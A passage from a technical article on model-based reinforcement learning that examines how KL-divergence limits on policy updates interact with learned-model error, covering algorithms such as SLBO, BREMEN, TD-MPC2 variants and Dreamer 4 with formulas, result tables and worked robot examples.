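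The experiment also covers only one-step predictions. In *Model-based reinforcement learning*, an article explaining the work, Janner (2020) points out that single-step predictions can stay accurate under policy shift while long chains of predictions still go wrong. In one test, the model replayed a 450-step sequence of hopping actions 1,000 times. The predictions spread apart and gradually lost the regular hopping motion. A flat error curve is therefore not enough to justify long rollouts.

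### Repeating the measurement on another task

The slope depends on the task, the model and the amount of data, so a published curve for one simulated robot says little about another. But the experiment is easy to copy:

1. Collect a batch of real data with the current policy, hold back part of it for testing, and fit the model as usual.
2. Improve the policy inside the model without refitting. Save a copy at regular intervals, and continue well past the point where the round would normally end.
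3. Run each saved copy briefly in the real environment. On the states it visits, record the model's prediction error and the copy's average KL divergence from the data-collecting policy.
4. Plot error against KL and fit a line through the points near zero.
5. Decide how much error the task can tolerate. Subtract the error at zero shift and divide by the slope.

Suppose the model's error is 0.020 at zero policy shift and rises by 0.01 for every 0.1 nats. If the task tolerates an error of 0.05, the policy can shift by up to 0.3 nats. After more data collection, the error might start at 0.012 and rise half as fast, which would raise the limit to 0.76 nats. This limit applies to the total policy shift over the whole round, not to a single update.

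Choosing the tolerable error is the hard part. If the runs in step 3 are long enough to give a return, the agent can compare each copy's real return with the model's prediction. A sensible cap is the distance at which the real return stops improving while the predicted return keeps rising.

Ten copies at 1,000 steps each would use 10,000 real steps. For the robot that acts ten times a second, that's about 17 minutes, or two rounds' worth of data. The agent can add these data to its training set afterwards. The slope falls as data accumulate, so a distance measured early in training will probably be too short later on, which is safer than being too long.

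The saved copies of the policy should come from real policy optimisation, not from random changes. Optimisation moves the policy towards whatever the model overrates, so a randomly changed policy at the same KL would probably reveal less model error.

The copies should also sample their actions, as the data-collecting policy does. Researchers often test a policy by always taking its mean action, but *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals* (2026) notes that a deterministic policy has infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian one. The paper also covers policies that squash their Gaussian actions through a tanh function to keep them within physical limits. If both policies use the same squashing, it does not change the KL between them, so the simple Gaussian formula still works.

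It's simplest to fit the line against KL, since the cap will be in KL and a straight line against total variation is a curve against KL.

Finally, such an experiment cannot measure the theoretical ε_m when the environment is deterministic, as most physics simulators are. The true next state is then a single point, and a model that predicts a Gaussian around it is at total variation distance 1, however narrow the Gaussian. In practice, the vertical axis has to show another measure of error, such as the model's validation loss or the distance between predicted and actual states.

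### A neighbourhood that grows with the model's accuracy

A year before the MBPO paper, Luo and colleagues had set out to avoid a penalty that stays large when the model is perfect. In their framework the agent subtracts a penalty D from the return that the model predicts. They ask for three properties:

- Within a distance δ of a reference policy, the model's return minus D never exceeds the real return.
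- D is zero if the model is exactly right.
- The agent can calculate D from the reference policy's real data.

In each round the agent chooses the policy and the model together to maximise a score, the model's return minus D, while keeping the policy within δ of the previous one. If the true dynamics are among those the model can represent, the real return never falls from one round to the next, and it converges to a local maximum. The real return never falls because the agent could always have kept the old policy and chosen the true model, for which D is zero and the score equals the old policy's real return. The chosen pair must score at least as high, and its real return is at least its score.

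Their most useful version of D measures error by its effect on value, meaning the return that the model predicts from a given state onwards:

D = κε₁ + κ²δε_max, where κ = γ/(1−γ)

The model's error for each state and action is the difference in value between the predicted next state and the true one. ε₁ is the average size of this error on the reference policy's data, and ε_max is its largest size in any state. The distance δ is an average of the square root of the KL divergence, so a policy 0.01 nats away in every state has δ = 0.1.

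Because δ multiplies ε_max, an agent with a more accurate model can use a larger neighbourhood and need fewer rounds. In a remark on this result, Luo and colleagues compare it with TRPO's surrogate, whose error depends only on the size of the neighbourhood. The table shows the trade-off between model accuracy and neighbourhood size at γ = 0.99 for an agent that accepts a loss of 10 from the second term.

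| Largest value error ε_max | Permitted δ | KL divergence, if equal in all states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 nats |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.0 nat |

A model ten times as accurate permits a KL divergence a hundred times as large. But to justify even 0.01 nats, the model's value error could be no more than 0.01 in any state, on a scale where returns go up to 100.

Luo and colleagues dropped the limit on δ when they turned the framework into a working algorithm, SLBO (stochastic lower bound optimisation). They had found that the model was accurate in a decent neighbourhood of the current policy without it. SLBO still uses TRPO, which limits the KL divergence of each policy update, but as in ME-TRPO there is no limit on the total shift over a round. Its main safeguard is to alternate between a few model updates and a few policy updates within each round, so that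 the policy never trains for long against the same model errors.

SLBO was tested on five simulated bodies, from a swimmer to a humanoid, in episodes of up to 500 steps. With one million real steps, it matched or outperformed model-free TRPO trained on eight million. The main comparison included a version of SLBO with a different model loss, but none that restored the limit on δ. The results therefore show that an agent can do well without this limit, but not whether the limit would have helped.

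The theory has a deeper problem. In February 2021, Luo and colleagues added a note saying that the conditions of their main theorem can't all hold unless the data already identify the true model. To see why, suppose that environments A and B are the same except that one action leads somewhere much better in A. The reference policy takes this action once in 10,000 steps, so a batch of 5,000 steps will probably not include it.

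If A is the real environment, model A is exactly right and its penalty must be zero. If B is the real environment, the data look the same, so model A's penalty is still zero, even though the model predicts a return that the agent can't get. This error affects a policy that takes the action once in 100 steps, and that policy is only 0.036 nats from the reference policy. The value-based D avoids the contradiction only because ε_max covers every state, including those missing from the data, so the agent can't calculate ε_max.

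Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that an agent planning with a learned model may not be able to tell from its recorded episodes, however many there are, whether a poor return came from the model or from how it used the model. This is because the model can be exact everywhere the agent went and wrong only about actions it never tried. A KL limit therefore seems to require, besides a good fit to past data, either an assumption about how the model generalises or some real trials of the new policy, as in Janner and colleagues' experiment.

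### Counting only the errors that affect the return

Total variation treats all wrong predictions alike, but many of them have no effect on the return. Luo and colleagues' proofs rest on an exact identity that takes this into account:

model return − real return = κ × average of (value of the predicted next state − value of the true next state)

The average is over the states and actions that the policy produces in the real environment, and the values are computed under the model. Errors that don't change the value have no effect, and optimistic and pessimistic errors can cancel. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) relies on a closely related inequality, and *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) applies the identity to the safety costs of a policy that moves from simulation to real use. There, the gap between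 simulation and reality makes safety harder to verify only if the simulation is optimistic.

Zhu and colleagues turn the same idea into a bound by multiplying the model's total variation error at each step by the span of its value function, the difference between its highest and lowest predicted values. Over 100 undiscounted steps with rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 per step could make the predicted return wrong by up to 49.5. If the predicted values never differ by more than 5, the same error can make it wrong by at most about 5. They would accept a new policy only if its predicted gain exceeds the sum of these bounds for the new and old policies.

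They also show that a model's accuracy can be a very misleading measure of its usefulness. An arbitrarily small error can reverse the model's ranking of two nearly equal actions, and a model at total variation distance 1 from the true dynamics can still give the exact value of every policy.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model trained for predictive accuracy may waste capacity on details irrelevant to the task, such as static on a television in the background. They recommend measuring the model's error on the states that relevant policies visit, by its effect on value. That seems right for deciding how far to trust a model, but it's riskier as a training objective. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*,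 show that the usual value-aware losses, including the one behind the game-playing agent MuZero, don't always lead to the correct model and value function, and propose corrections.

Another approach is to measure the error as a distance between predicted and true states, which also works for deterministic environments. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive such a bound that also covers errors in a learned reward function. It assumes that the dynamics, rewards and policy are smooth, so that nearby inputs give nearby outputs. The bound held in all 525 simulated configurations they tested, but at the median it overstated the real gap by a factor of about 65. In some configurations it was almost exact, so dividing it by 65 would make it invalid.

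The smoothness it requires is also hard to achieve. At γ = 0.99, if the policy's output changes by up to half as much as the state does, taking the same action in two nearby states must lead to next states no more than about two-thirds as far apart. By contrast, when a walking robot is about to fall, a small difference in its lean soon becomes a large one.

All of these measures still require knowing how the new policy's states compare with the data. Dann and colleagues handle this with a coverage constant, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often the pair occurs in the data. Multiplying the error on the data by this constant bounds the error under the new policy. Limiting this constant is much stricter than limiting KL. For two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation but different means, the ratio of action probabilities has no upper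 limit, however small the KL between them, because it keeps growing in the tail.

The ratio has a limit if the data come from a wider Gaussian. For example, when the data-collecting policy has twice the standard deviation of the new policy, and their means are one standard deviation of the new policy apart, no action is more than 2.4 times as likely under the new policy as in the data. This is a theoretical reason to add extra noise when collecting real data, as ME-TRPO does, and it suggests that the spread of the data can matter as much as how far the policy has moved.

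## Choosing what to stay close to, and the form of the limit

An algorithm that caps the policy shift has to measure the KL divergence from the policy that gathered the model's data. TRPO and ME-TRPO measure each update from the previous iterate, the policy just before it, so the reference moves with the policy. An algorithm can instead measure from the data-collecting policy itself, or from a clone learned from the recorded data. It must also keep the policy close to the reference, using a hard limit, a penalty or clipping.

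### The reference policy

In the earlier straight-line example, 100 updates of 0.01 nats, each measured from the previous iterate, added up to a policy shift of 100 nats. If the policy must instead stay within 0.5 nats of the data-collecting policy, the shift can't exceed 0.5 nats however many updates the round contains, because the reference stays fixed throughout the round. The calculation takes little compute, as the agent only has to keep a copy of the network that collected the data.

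Sometimes no copy of the data-collecting policy exists, for example when human operators produced the data. The agent can then use behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, and measure the KL divergence from that network. The clone's error adds to the shift. For Gaussians with equal variance, a policy within δ nats of the clone is at most (√δ + √c)² nats from the true data-collecting policy, where c is the divergence between that policy and the clone. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.02, the shift is at most 0.72 nats.

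Cloning works less well on data from several policies. If half the recordings steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the mean of a single Gaussian fitted to both steers straight at the obstacle. An agent that keeps all its old data has a similar problem, because its model learns from the data of every past policy and there is no single data-collecting policy to stay close to. Staying close to the latest policy is a cautious choice, since the model may also be accurate around the older ones.

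Refitting the model each round on data from the current policy alone removes the ambiguity. Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Policy Iteration*, analyse an algorithm of this kind. In each round it:

1. runs the current policy π in the real environment and fits a model to the resulting data;
2. searches in the model for a better policy, η, whose average total variation distance from π is at most α;
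3. trains π to imitate η, moving it by at most β.

The search can be slow, like the tree search in the Go program AlphaGo Zero, whereas π is a network that runs quickly. Both limits are measured from π, which is both the previous iterate and the policy that collected the data, so the total shift in a round can't exceed β.

Their bound on the real return of η, rewritten for rewards instead of costs, is:

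return(η) ≥ return(π) + Δ(α) − O( γε_m/(1−γ) + γα/(1−γ)² )

Δ(α) is what the best policy within α would gain in the real environment, and ε_m is the model's average error on π's data. A larger α raises both the possible gain and the possible loss. At γ = 0.99, ignoring the constants hidden by the O, α is multiplied by 9,900 and the model error by only 99. As in the bound by Janner and colleagues, changing the policy adds to the possible loss even when the model is perfect. The model only has to be accurate near π, but older data doesn't help the agent fit it.

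### BREMEN

BREMEN (Behavior-Regularized Model-Ensemble) starts a long series of TRPO updates from a clone. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* for settings such as robotics and health care, where each new policy must be checked before use. They therefore counted deployments, the number of different policies that collect data. By their count, ME-TRPO needs 100 to 300, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm that changes its policy after every real step, needs up to a million.

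One deployment of BREMEN goes like this:

1. Collect 100,000 or 200,000 real steps with the current policy.
2. Train an ensemble of five models on all the data so far.
3. Clone the data-collecting policy from the newest batch only.
4. Replace the current policy with a Gaussian policy whose mean is the clone's output.
5. Run 2,000 TRPO updates (6,000 for the hopper) on imagined rollouts, picking a model at random for each imagined step, as in ME-TRPO.

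The fifth step doesn't use the clone. Each update's KL limit is measured from the previous policy, so nothing explicitly stops the policy from drifting away from the clone over many updates. Matsushima and colleagues call this implicit KL control, on the idea that a policy that starts near the data and takes limited steps will tend to stay there.

BREMEN learned to control a simulated ant and half-cheetah in five deployments, and a hopper and a two-legged walker in ten. ME-TRPO, SAC and two methods designed for fixed datasets often made hardly any progress with so few deployments, despite an extensive search for good settings for ME-TRPO and SAC. BREMEN also did better than ME-TRPO with 500 deployments and the same amount of data. Without a limit on deployments, SAC learned from much less data than BREMEN, but it deployed a new policy at every step.

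It isn't obvious why the clone should help here, because ME-TRPO also begins each round from the policy that has just collected the data, and a clone of that policy should be nearly identical to it. Re-fitting the network may help in some other way, or the difference may come from BREMEN's other settings.

The comparison on fixed datasets is more informative. ME-TRPO has no cloning step, so it starts from an untrained policy in this comparison. Matsushima and colleagues collected data with a partly trained SAC policy and gave each method a million, 100,000 or 50,000 transitions (single steps of recorded experience). They also tested BRAC, a model-free method that penalises KL divergence from an estimate of the data-collecting policy. The table gives average total reward over five runs.

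| Transitions | Task | Clone alone | BRAC | ME-TRPO | BREMEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Ant | 1,321 | 2,072 | 1,258 | 3,328 |
| | Half-cheetah | 4,281 | 7,192 | 1,804 | 8,055 |
| | Hopper | 1,341 | 1,422 | 518 | 2,058 |
| | Walker | 1,421 | 2,239 | 211 | 2,346 |
| 100,000 | Ant | 1,330 | −157 | 974 | 1,633 |
| | Half-cheetah | 4,266 | 2,505 | 2 | 6,095 |
| | Hopper | 1,322 | 1,310 | 307 | 2,191 |
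| | Walker | 1,426 | 2,162 | 10 | 2,132 |
| 50,000 | Ant | 1,270 | −878 | 938 | 1,347 |
| | Half-cheetah | 4,230 | −597 | −73 | 5,823 |
| | Hopper | 1,249 | 1,277 | 152 | 1,632 |
| | Walker | 1,420 | 976 | 176 | 2,280 |

ME-TRPO scored below the clone on every task at every dataset size, although, like BREMEN, it used an ensemble and KL-limited updates. BREMEN always scored above the clone, though only barely for the ant with 50,000 transitions. BRAC was competitive with a million transitions, and one variant narrowly beat BREMEN on the walker, but its scores often collapsed with less data. Some of BREMEN's scores varied a lot. For example, the standard deviation for the hopper was 852 with a million transitions.

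These results are good evidence for starting from the clone, but they don't separate two reasons why it might help. The clone is near the data, where the model is accurate, but it is also a half-competent policy, which would be a useful starting point even with a perfect model.

Matsushima and colleagues also ran the methods on a million transitions from a policy that acts at random, so the clone had little skill. ME-TRPO then scored 2,221 on the ant, against 905 for BREMEN and 989 for the clone. BREMEN scored higher on the half-cheetah, 3,627 to 2,701, and both did very badly on the hopper and walker. Starting close to a poor policy seems to have hurt BREMEN on the ant.

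Four further datasets were mixed, with 40% of the steps from the SAC policy, 40% from a noisier version of it and 20% from random actions. On all four, BREMEN beat BRAC on the ant, half-cheetah and hopper but lost on the walker, for example by 1,710 to 3,204. Matsushima and colleagues suggest the cause may be the model's relatively large error on the walker.

### Two thousand small steps

Matsushima and colleagues tried KL limits of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1.0 nats per update. They chose 0.1 for the half-cheetah and 0.05 for the other three environments, which is five to ten times TRPO's usual limit of 0.01. They published learning curves for different numbers of updates, amounts of noise and ensemble sizes, but no scores for the different KL limits, so readers can't tell whether 0.01 was nearly as good or far worse.

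They also derived a bound on the policy shift, in total variation distance:

ε_π ≤ √(c/2) + T√(δ/2)

Here T is the number of updates and c is the largest KL divergence between the data-collecting policy and the clone in any state. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to turn each KL limit into a limit on total variation distance. These limits can then be added because total variation, unlike KL, obeys the triangle inequality.

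With δ = 0.05, each update adds 0.158 to the bound. If the cloning is perfect, the bound is 0.95 after six updates and 1.11 after seven. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information from the seventh update onwards. BREMEN ran at least 2,000 updates per deployment, which makes the bound at least 316.

The bound stays below 1 over 2,000 updates only if δ is under 0.0000005 nats. Even that assumes the limit holds in every state, whereas TRPO only limits the average KL across states. Using the bound to choose δ would therefore rule out every value that Matsushima and colleagues tried.

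The bound is so loose because it covers the case where every update moves the policy in the same direction, which BREMEN's policies can't do for long. Each update of 0.05 nats can move the mean of a Gaussian by 0.32σ, so 2,000 of them in the same direction would move it over 600σ. But BREMEN passes the mean through a tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and the tuned version adds noise with σ = 0.1, so two means can be at most 20σ apart in any action dimension. That still allows a KL of 200 nats per dimension, so the tanh alone doesn't keep the policy near its data.

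Whether the updates cancel out, stall or add up has to be measured. Matsushima and colleagues plotted the KL divergence between the policy being trained and the last one deployed, and found that policies that started from a clone stayed close to the deployed policy while their returns improved. On the fixed datasets, the model's error also tended to grow less for these policies than for those that started untrained.

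Such a measurement gives the actual policy shift, which an agent can compare with a curve of model error against KL like the one described earlier. Like TRPO's limit, though, the measurement is only an average over states.

The same plots show that policies with an explicit KL penalty and no cloned start moved further from the last deployed policy. Matsushima and colleagues conclude that the penalty is unnecessary, but every version with a penalty also lacked the cloned start, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. An untrained policy starts far from the data, and the penalty has to pull it close to the data through updates of limited size. A fair test of the penalty would have included a version with both the penalty and the cloned start.

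### Hard limit, penalty or clipping

A hard limit maximises the predicted gain subject to KL ≤ δ. A penalty maximises the predicted gain minus λ times the KL, so λ sets the trade-off between return and closeness. For any single update, some λ gives the same result as a given δ, but a fixed λ and a fixed δ behave very differently over a whole training run.

To see the difference, take a Gaussian policy whose predicted return rises by g for each unit that the mean moves. The two methods move the mean by:

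- hard limit: d = σ√(2δ)
- penalty: d = gσ²/λ

As in TRPO, the length of the step under the hard limit doesn't depend on the magnitude of the gradient g, but under the penalty the length is proportional to that magnitude. If a model error makes g ten times too large, the penalty makes the step ten times as long, with 100 times the KL divergence. That is a good reason to prefer a hard limit when training a policy in a learned model.

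The hard limit has the opposite weakness of taking a full-length step even when the predicted gain is tiny or pure noise. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (Lazić, Hao and colleagues, 2021) shows what this can do in a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and two actions (arms), one of which gives a higher average reward. The agent acts 20 times, estimates the difference between the arms, updates its policy and repeats. This problem is simple enough for the agent to compute both kinds of update exactly.

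Suppose the better arm's average reward is 0.5 higher and each reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then the worse arm looks better in at least 13% of batches, and in those batches the policy moves as far as the hard limit allows in the wrong direction. With a limit of 1 nat, one misleading batch reduces the probability of choosing the better arm to 0.37 or less, even if it was almost 1 before. With a limit of 0.1 nats, the probability falls to 0.90 or less.

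A KL penalty measured from the previous iterate reacts much less. After k updates, the probability of the better arm depends on the sum of all k estimated differences:

π(better arm) = e^S / (1 + e^S), where S = (1/λ) × (sum of the estimated differences)

If S has reached 5, the probability is 0.993. A misleading batch that lowers S by 0.3 reduces the probability only to 0.991. The noise averages out over the updates because each update adds to the previous ones.

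Lazić and colleagues prove that the agent's regret (the reward it loses by not always choosing the better arm) grows in proportion to time under a fixed hard limit, and more slowly than that under the penalty. In their simulations, the penalised policy converged to the better arm in every setting, while the constrained policy found it quickly but kept switching away.

The constrained policy's losses needn't be large. In the example with a limit of 0.1 nats, the proof shows only that the policy loses at least about 0.003 per action, compared with 0.5 each time it chooses the worse arm. The actual loss may be higher, but a smaller limit or larger batches reduce it. TRPO's large batches probably explain part of its success, as Lazić and colleagues also suggest.

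The bandit result is less worrying inside a learned model than on real data, because imagined steps take little compute. But model errors persist until the next refit, so adding up the estimates makes the effect of those errors grow instead of averaging it out. A penalty measured from the previous iterate therefore doesn't prevent model exploitation.

Measuring the penalty from the data-collecting policy helps. In the Gaussian example, 100 updates penalised relative to the previous iterate can move the mean 100 times as far as one update. If the penalty is measured from the data-collecting policy, the optimal mean stays gσ²/λ from that policy's mean, however many updates follow. This distance is still proportional to g, so a severe enough model error can cause a large shift despite the penalty.

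PPO, as Lazić and colleagues describe it, approximates TRPO by maximising a version of the surrogate that clips the ratio of each sampled action's new probability to its old one, usually at 0.8 and 1.2. If an action has an advantage of 3 and the new policy is 1.5 times as likely to take it, the action contributes 4.5 to the unclipped surrogate but only 3.6 to the clipped one. Once the ratio passes 1.2, making an action with a positive advantage more likely does not increase the clipped surrogate further.

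For a Gaussian policy and an action one σ from the old mean, PPO's probability ratio reaches 1.2 when the mean has moved about 0.2σ towards the action, a KL of about 0.02 nats. That is similar to TRPO's limit, but PPO's clipping is much less strict because it only removes the incentive to go further and doesn't pull the policy back if an update has overshot. Nearly half of actions fall within about 0.6σ of the old mean, and for these no shift of the mean can raise the ratio to 1.2.

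When a policy is trained on rollouts from a model, the "old" policy is the one that generated the latest batch. The reference therefore changes with every batch, so clipping allows the same drift over a round as TRPO's limit.

### Staying close to a planner

Several recent agents penalise the learned policy's KL divergence from the policy that produced their data. Some of them extend TD-MPC2, which plans with its model at every real step. Its planner samples many short action sequences, simulates them in the model, shifts its sampling towards the best ones and repeats, then carries out the first action of the resulting plan. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards to an estimate of the final state's value. A learned policy suggests some of the sequences and also helps to train the value estimate.

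The planner therefore collects the data, and the learned policy can drift towards actions that the planner never takes. The agent has no data on those actions, so it cannot correct its value estimates for them. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured how far TD-MPC2 overestimated the learned policy's value. The overestimate was 15% for a simulated hopper, 231% for a trotting dog and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61 controls.

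Lin and colleagues' remedy takes fewer than ten lines of code. The agent already computes the planner's action distribution at every step, so it stores the distribution with the data and penalises the learned policy for straying from it. This reduced the overestimation and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on a set of humanoid tasks. They also tried a much weaker penalty, and training the policy only to imitate the planner, without maximising value. All three versions did about equally well on the two tasks tested, and they concluded that the strength of the penalty has little effect.

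That conclusion doesn't hold on harder tasks. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, varied the penalty coefficient λ over a wider range. Their method reduces to TD-MPC2 when λ = 0 and to BMPC, an earlier method that only imitates the planner, when λ is infinite. The table shows final returns, averaged over the middle half of the runs.

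| Penalty coefficient λ | Dog and simpler humanoid tasks, overall | Harder humanoid tasks, overall | Humanoid running | Humanoid balancing, simple version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TD-MPC2) | 886 | 255 | 149 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 940 | 532 | 899 | 69 |
| 1 | 939 | 723 | 907 | 363 |
| 9 | 938 | 744 | 884 | 690 |
| Infinite (BMPC) | 936 | 590 | 828 | 87 |

Any penalty was enough on the running task, where scores range only from 828 to 907. Results on the dog-trotting task were just as insensitive to the penalty. Lin and colleagues had used these two tasks, which explains why they saw no effect. On the balancing task, the policy learned well only with a strong penalty that still left it some freedom to maximise value.

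The overall scores come from five runs per task and have wide, overlapping confidence intervals, for example 438 to 912 for λ = 9 and 261 to 868 for pure imitation. The advantage of an intermediate penalty is therefore clearer on individual tasks than overall.

The KL penalty also enters the value estimate, so the policy is penalised for expected future divergence as well as divergence at the current step. The stored planner distributions come from many past versions of the planner, so the reference is partly out of date. Serra-Gomez and colleagues therefore trained another network to approximate the planner and measured the KL from that network instead. This worked as well as or better than using the stored distributions directly. The way they trained the network also affected exploration, as discussed in "Keeping exploration alive under a KL limit".

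A planner has an advantage over a fixed clone as a reference because it improves as the learned policy supplies better candidate actions. Staying close to the planner therefore doesn't limit the policy to its original skill level.

Keeping the policy close to the planner doesn't solve every problem, though. In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) found that the method of Lin and colleagues scored only 98 on a hard balancing task with a target of 800, and 199 on a hurdles task with a target of 700. They kept that method's penalty but changed how the agent learns and uses its value estimates, and gave more weight to imitating successful episodes. The scores rose to 387 and 466, with large differences between runs, but the score on a running task fell from 852 to 658.

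All this evidence concerns errors in the value estimate more than errors in the dynamics model. It supports staying close to the data-collecting policy, but it doesn't show how far an agent can trust long imagined rollouts.

### Staying close to recorded behaviour

Dreamer 4 relies much more heavily on imagined rollouts. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no access to the game during learning. The agent first learns a model of the game from the videos and the players' actions. It then learns a policy by cloning the players' behaviour, and finally improves this policy by reinforcement learning inside the model.

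In the final stage, a frozen copy of the cloned policy serves as the reference. The algorithm raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of actions with a negative one. It also adds a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.3, for moving away from the frozen copy. Only the sign of the advantage counts, so an action with an implausibly high predicted reward pushes the policy no harder than one with a slightly positive advantage. This removes much of the weakness of a fixed penalty coefficient described above. Hafner and colleagues report that the balance between the terms is very robust in practice.

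The Dreamer 4 agent obtained diamonds, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in 0.7% of its hour-long games. It was the first agent to do so from recorded data alone. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29% of games, compared with 11% for a pretrained vision-language model fine-tuned to imitate the players. Training in imagination also consistently improved on Dreamer 4's cloned policy. These comparisons show that an agent can gain a lot from imagined practice near a cloned policy. They don't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because the main experiments turn all of imagination training on or off.

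*Dream to Remember* (2026), a paper on training robots on a sequence of new tasks, uses a similar anchor. A small module steers a frozen robot policy, and training penalises the squared distance between the steered actions and the ones the frozen policy would have taken. For Gaussian policies with a fixed σ, the squared distance between means is proportional to a KL penalty. When the module trains in the real environment instead of the model, the method sets the penalty to zero because the rewards are real and there is no model error to exploit.

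Staying close to recorded behaviour helps only if the model is accurate there, and it may not be if the data are narrow. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, found that video models trained on successful demonstrations tend to ignore the commanded action. Experts perform a task in nearly the same way each time, so a model can predict the next image well without learning what the action does. Such a model might wrongly predict that a robot will pick up a cup even if it closes its gripper slightly too early. A tight KL limit wouldn't prevent this error, because the action is so close to the recorded ones.

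Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's policy on the recordings in which players accomplished a task, but trained its dynamics model on a uniform sample of all the recordings to avoid making the model too optimistic.

Bateman and colleagues instead collected new data, rewarding the robot for trying actions whose effects the existing data didn't show. With 500 of these episodes added to 3,000 demonstrations, the model responded to commands for the robot's hand as well as one trained on 300,000 demonstrations. For an agent with very uniform data, a few hundred varied episodes may therefore help more than a better-tuned KL limit.

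## Choosing the size of the step

Any form of KL limit needs a numerical value. We can calculate with simple arithmetic how that value affects the amount of real data needed, but we need experiments to find out how far a policy can safely move.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot's Gaussian policy has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 and its mean action is 3 units from the best one. In each round the agent collects 3,000 real steps, fits its model and moves the policy once, as far as the KL limit allows. Rearranging the earlier formula, KL = d²/(2σ²), gives the distance that the mean can move in a round:

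d = σ√(2δ)

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a paper on robots that learn with human help, similarly converts a KL limit around a human reference policy into a limit on the distance between the learned policy's mean action and the reference policy's mean action in each state.

| KL limit δ | Mean moves per round | Rounds needed | Real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
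| 0.01 | 0.07 | 43 | 129,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 14 | 42,000 |
| 0.18 | 0.30 | 10 | 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 6 | 18,000 |

A robot that acts ten times a second needs about three and a half hours of real experience under the tightest limit and half an hour under the loosest. Loosening the limit from 0.01 to 0.1 saves 87,000 real steps, but loosening it further to 0.5 saves only 24,000.

Suppose the model is accurate only while the mean stays within 0.3 units of the mean of the policy that collected the data. Setting d = 0.3 gives δ = 0.3²/(2 × 0.5²) = 0.18, the largest limit that keeps the policy inside that range. With δ = 0.5, the mean could move 0.5 units, which is 0.2 units beyond the range where the model is accurate.

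A limit of 0.5 could still give at least as much average progress per round as the safe limit. This requires at least six rounds in ten to succeed if a failed round leaves the policy unchanged, or eight in ten if it moves the policy 0.5 units the wrong way. *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search* (2015) describes the KL limit as a step size that speeds up learning when it is large but risks steps that bring no improvement.

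The counts in the table are minimums because every move in the example goes straight towards the best action, whereas real gradients are noisy and model errors can push updates off course. The example also has only one update per round. When a round has many updates, the example's δ corresponds to the total policy shift, not to the limit on each update.

The example also keeps σ fixed. If σ fell to 0.25, a limit of 0.18 nats would move the mean by only 0.15 units per round, and the policy would need 20 rounds. A model that is accurate within 0.3 units would then seem to allow a much looser limit of 0.72 nats. But a less random policy collects less varied data, so the model's accurate range would probably shrink as well.

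That range should grow as data accumulate. If it started at 0.3 and grew by 10% each round, and the limit grew with it, the robot would need 8 rounds instead of 10. Collecting only 1,500 real steps per round would halve the data the robot needs if the range stayed the same, but the range may be smaller for a model fitted to less data.

When a robot has several joints, the KL adds up over all of them. With six joints, each 3 units from its best position, the total distance is 7.3 units, and a limit of 0.18 requires 25 rounds instead of 10. These calculations leave out the states that the policy visits, which may become unlike the model's training data even when every action stays within the accurate range.

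### Four ways to pace the policy and the model

Rajeswaran and colleagues test this trade-off most directly. They treat training as the game Murphy describes between a policy player and a model player. Each player can change a little or a lot in each round, which gives four schemes.

| Scheme | Policy in each round | Model in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent ascent (GDA) | One small improvement | One small improvement | Slow, with large fluctuations |
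| Best response (BR) | Many updates, close to the best for the model | Thorough fit to the policy's latest data | Unstable |
| Policy as leader (PAL) | A few cautious updates | Thorough fit to recent data | Fast and steady |
| Model as leader (MAL) | Many updates, close to the best for the model | Light training on all past data | Steady, but slower than PAL |

The word "leader" comes from Stackelberg games, in which one player moves first and takes into account how the other will respond. For this to work in practice, the follower has to adapt quickly and the leader slowly. PAL also refits the model before improving the policy, whereas GDA improves the policy inside the previous round's model.

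Rajeswaran and colleagues compared the schemes on four simulated robots: a three-fingered claw that turns a faucet, a four-legged robot that turns to face a given direction, a seven-joint arm that reaches for targets, and a 24-joint hand that reorients a pen. The goal changed at random in every episode. They ran each scheme with five random seeds and measured the success rate.

GDA eventually succeeded nearly every time, but it learned far more slowly than PAL and MAL. On the claw and the four-legged robot it needed about as much data as the model-free SAC. Its performance also fluctuated rapidly, even though neither player took large steps. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute these fluctuations to the two players' updates, which don't jointly optimise any single objective. Small policy steps therefore don't guarantee steady learning if the model lags behind.

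BR never made consistent progress. Each large policy change produced data unlike what the model had been trained on, and each thorough refit then changed the model that the policy relied on. MAL also makes large policy changes in each round but learned steadily, possibly because its model keeps training on all the old data and so stays accurate around earlier policies.

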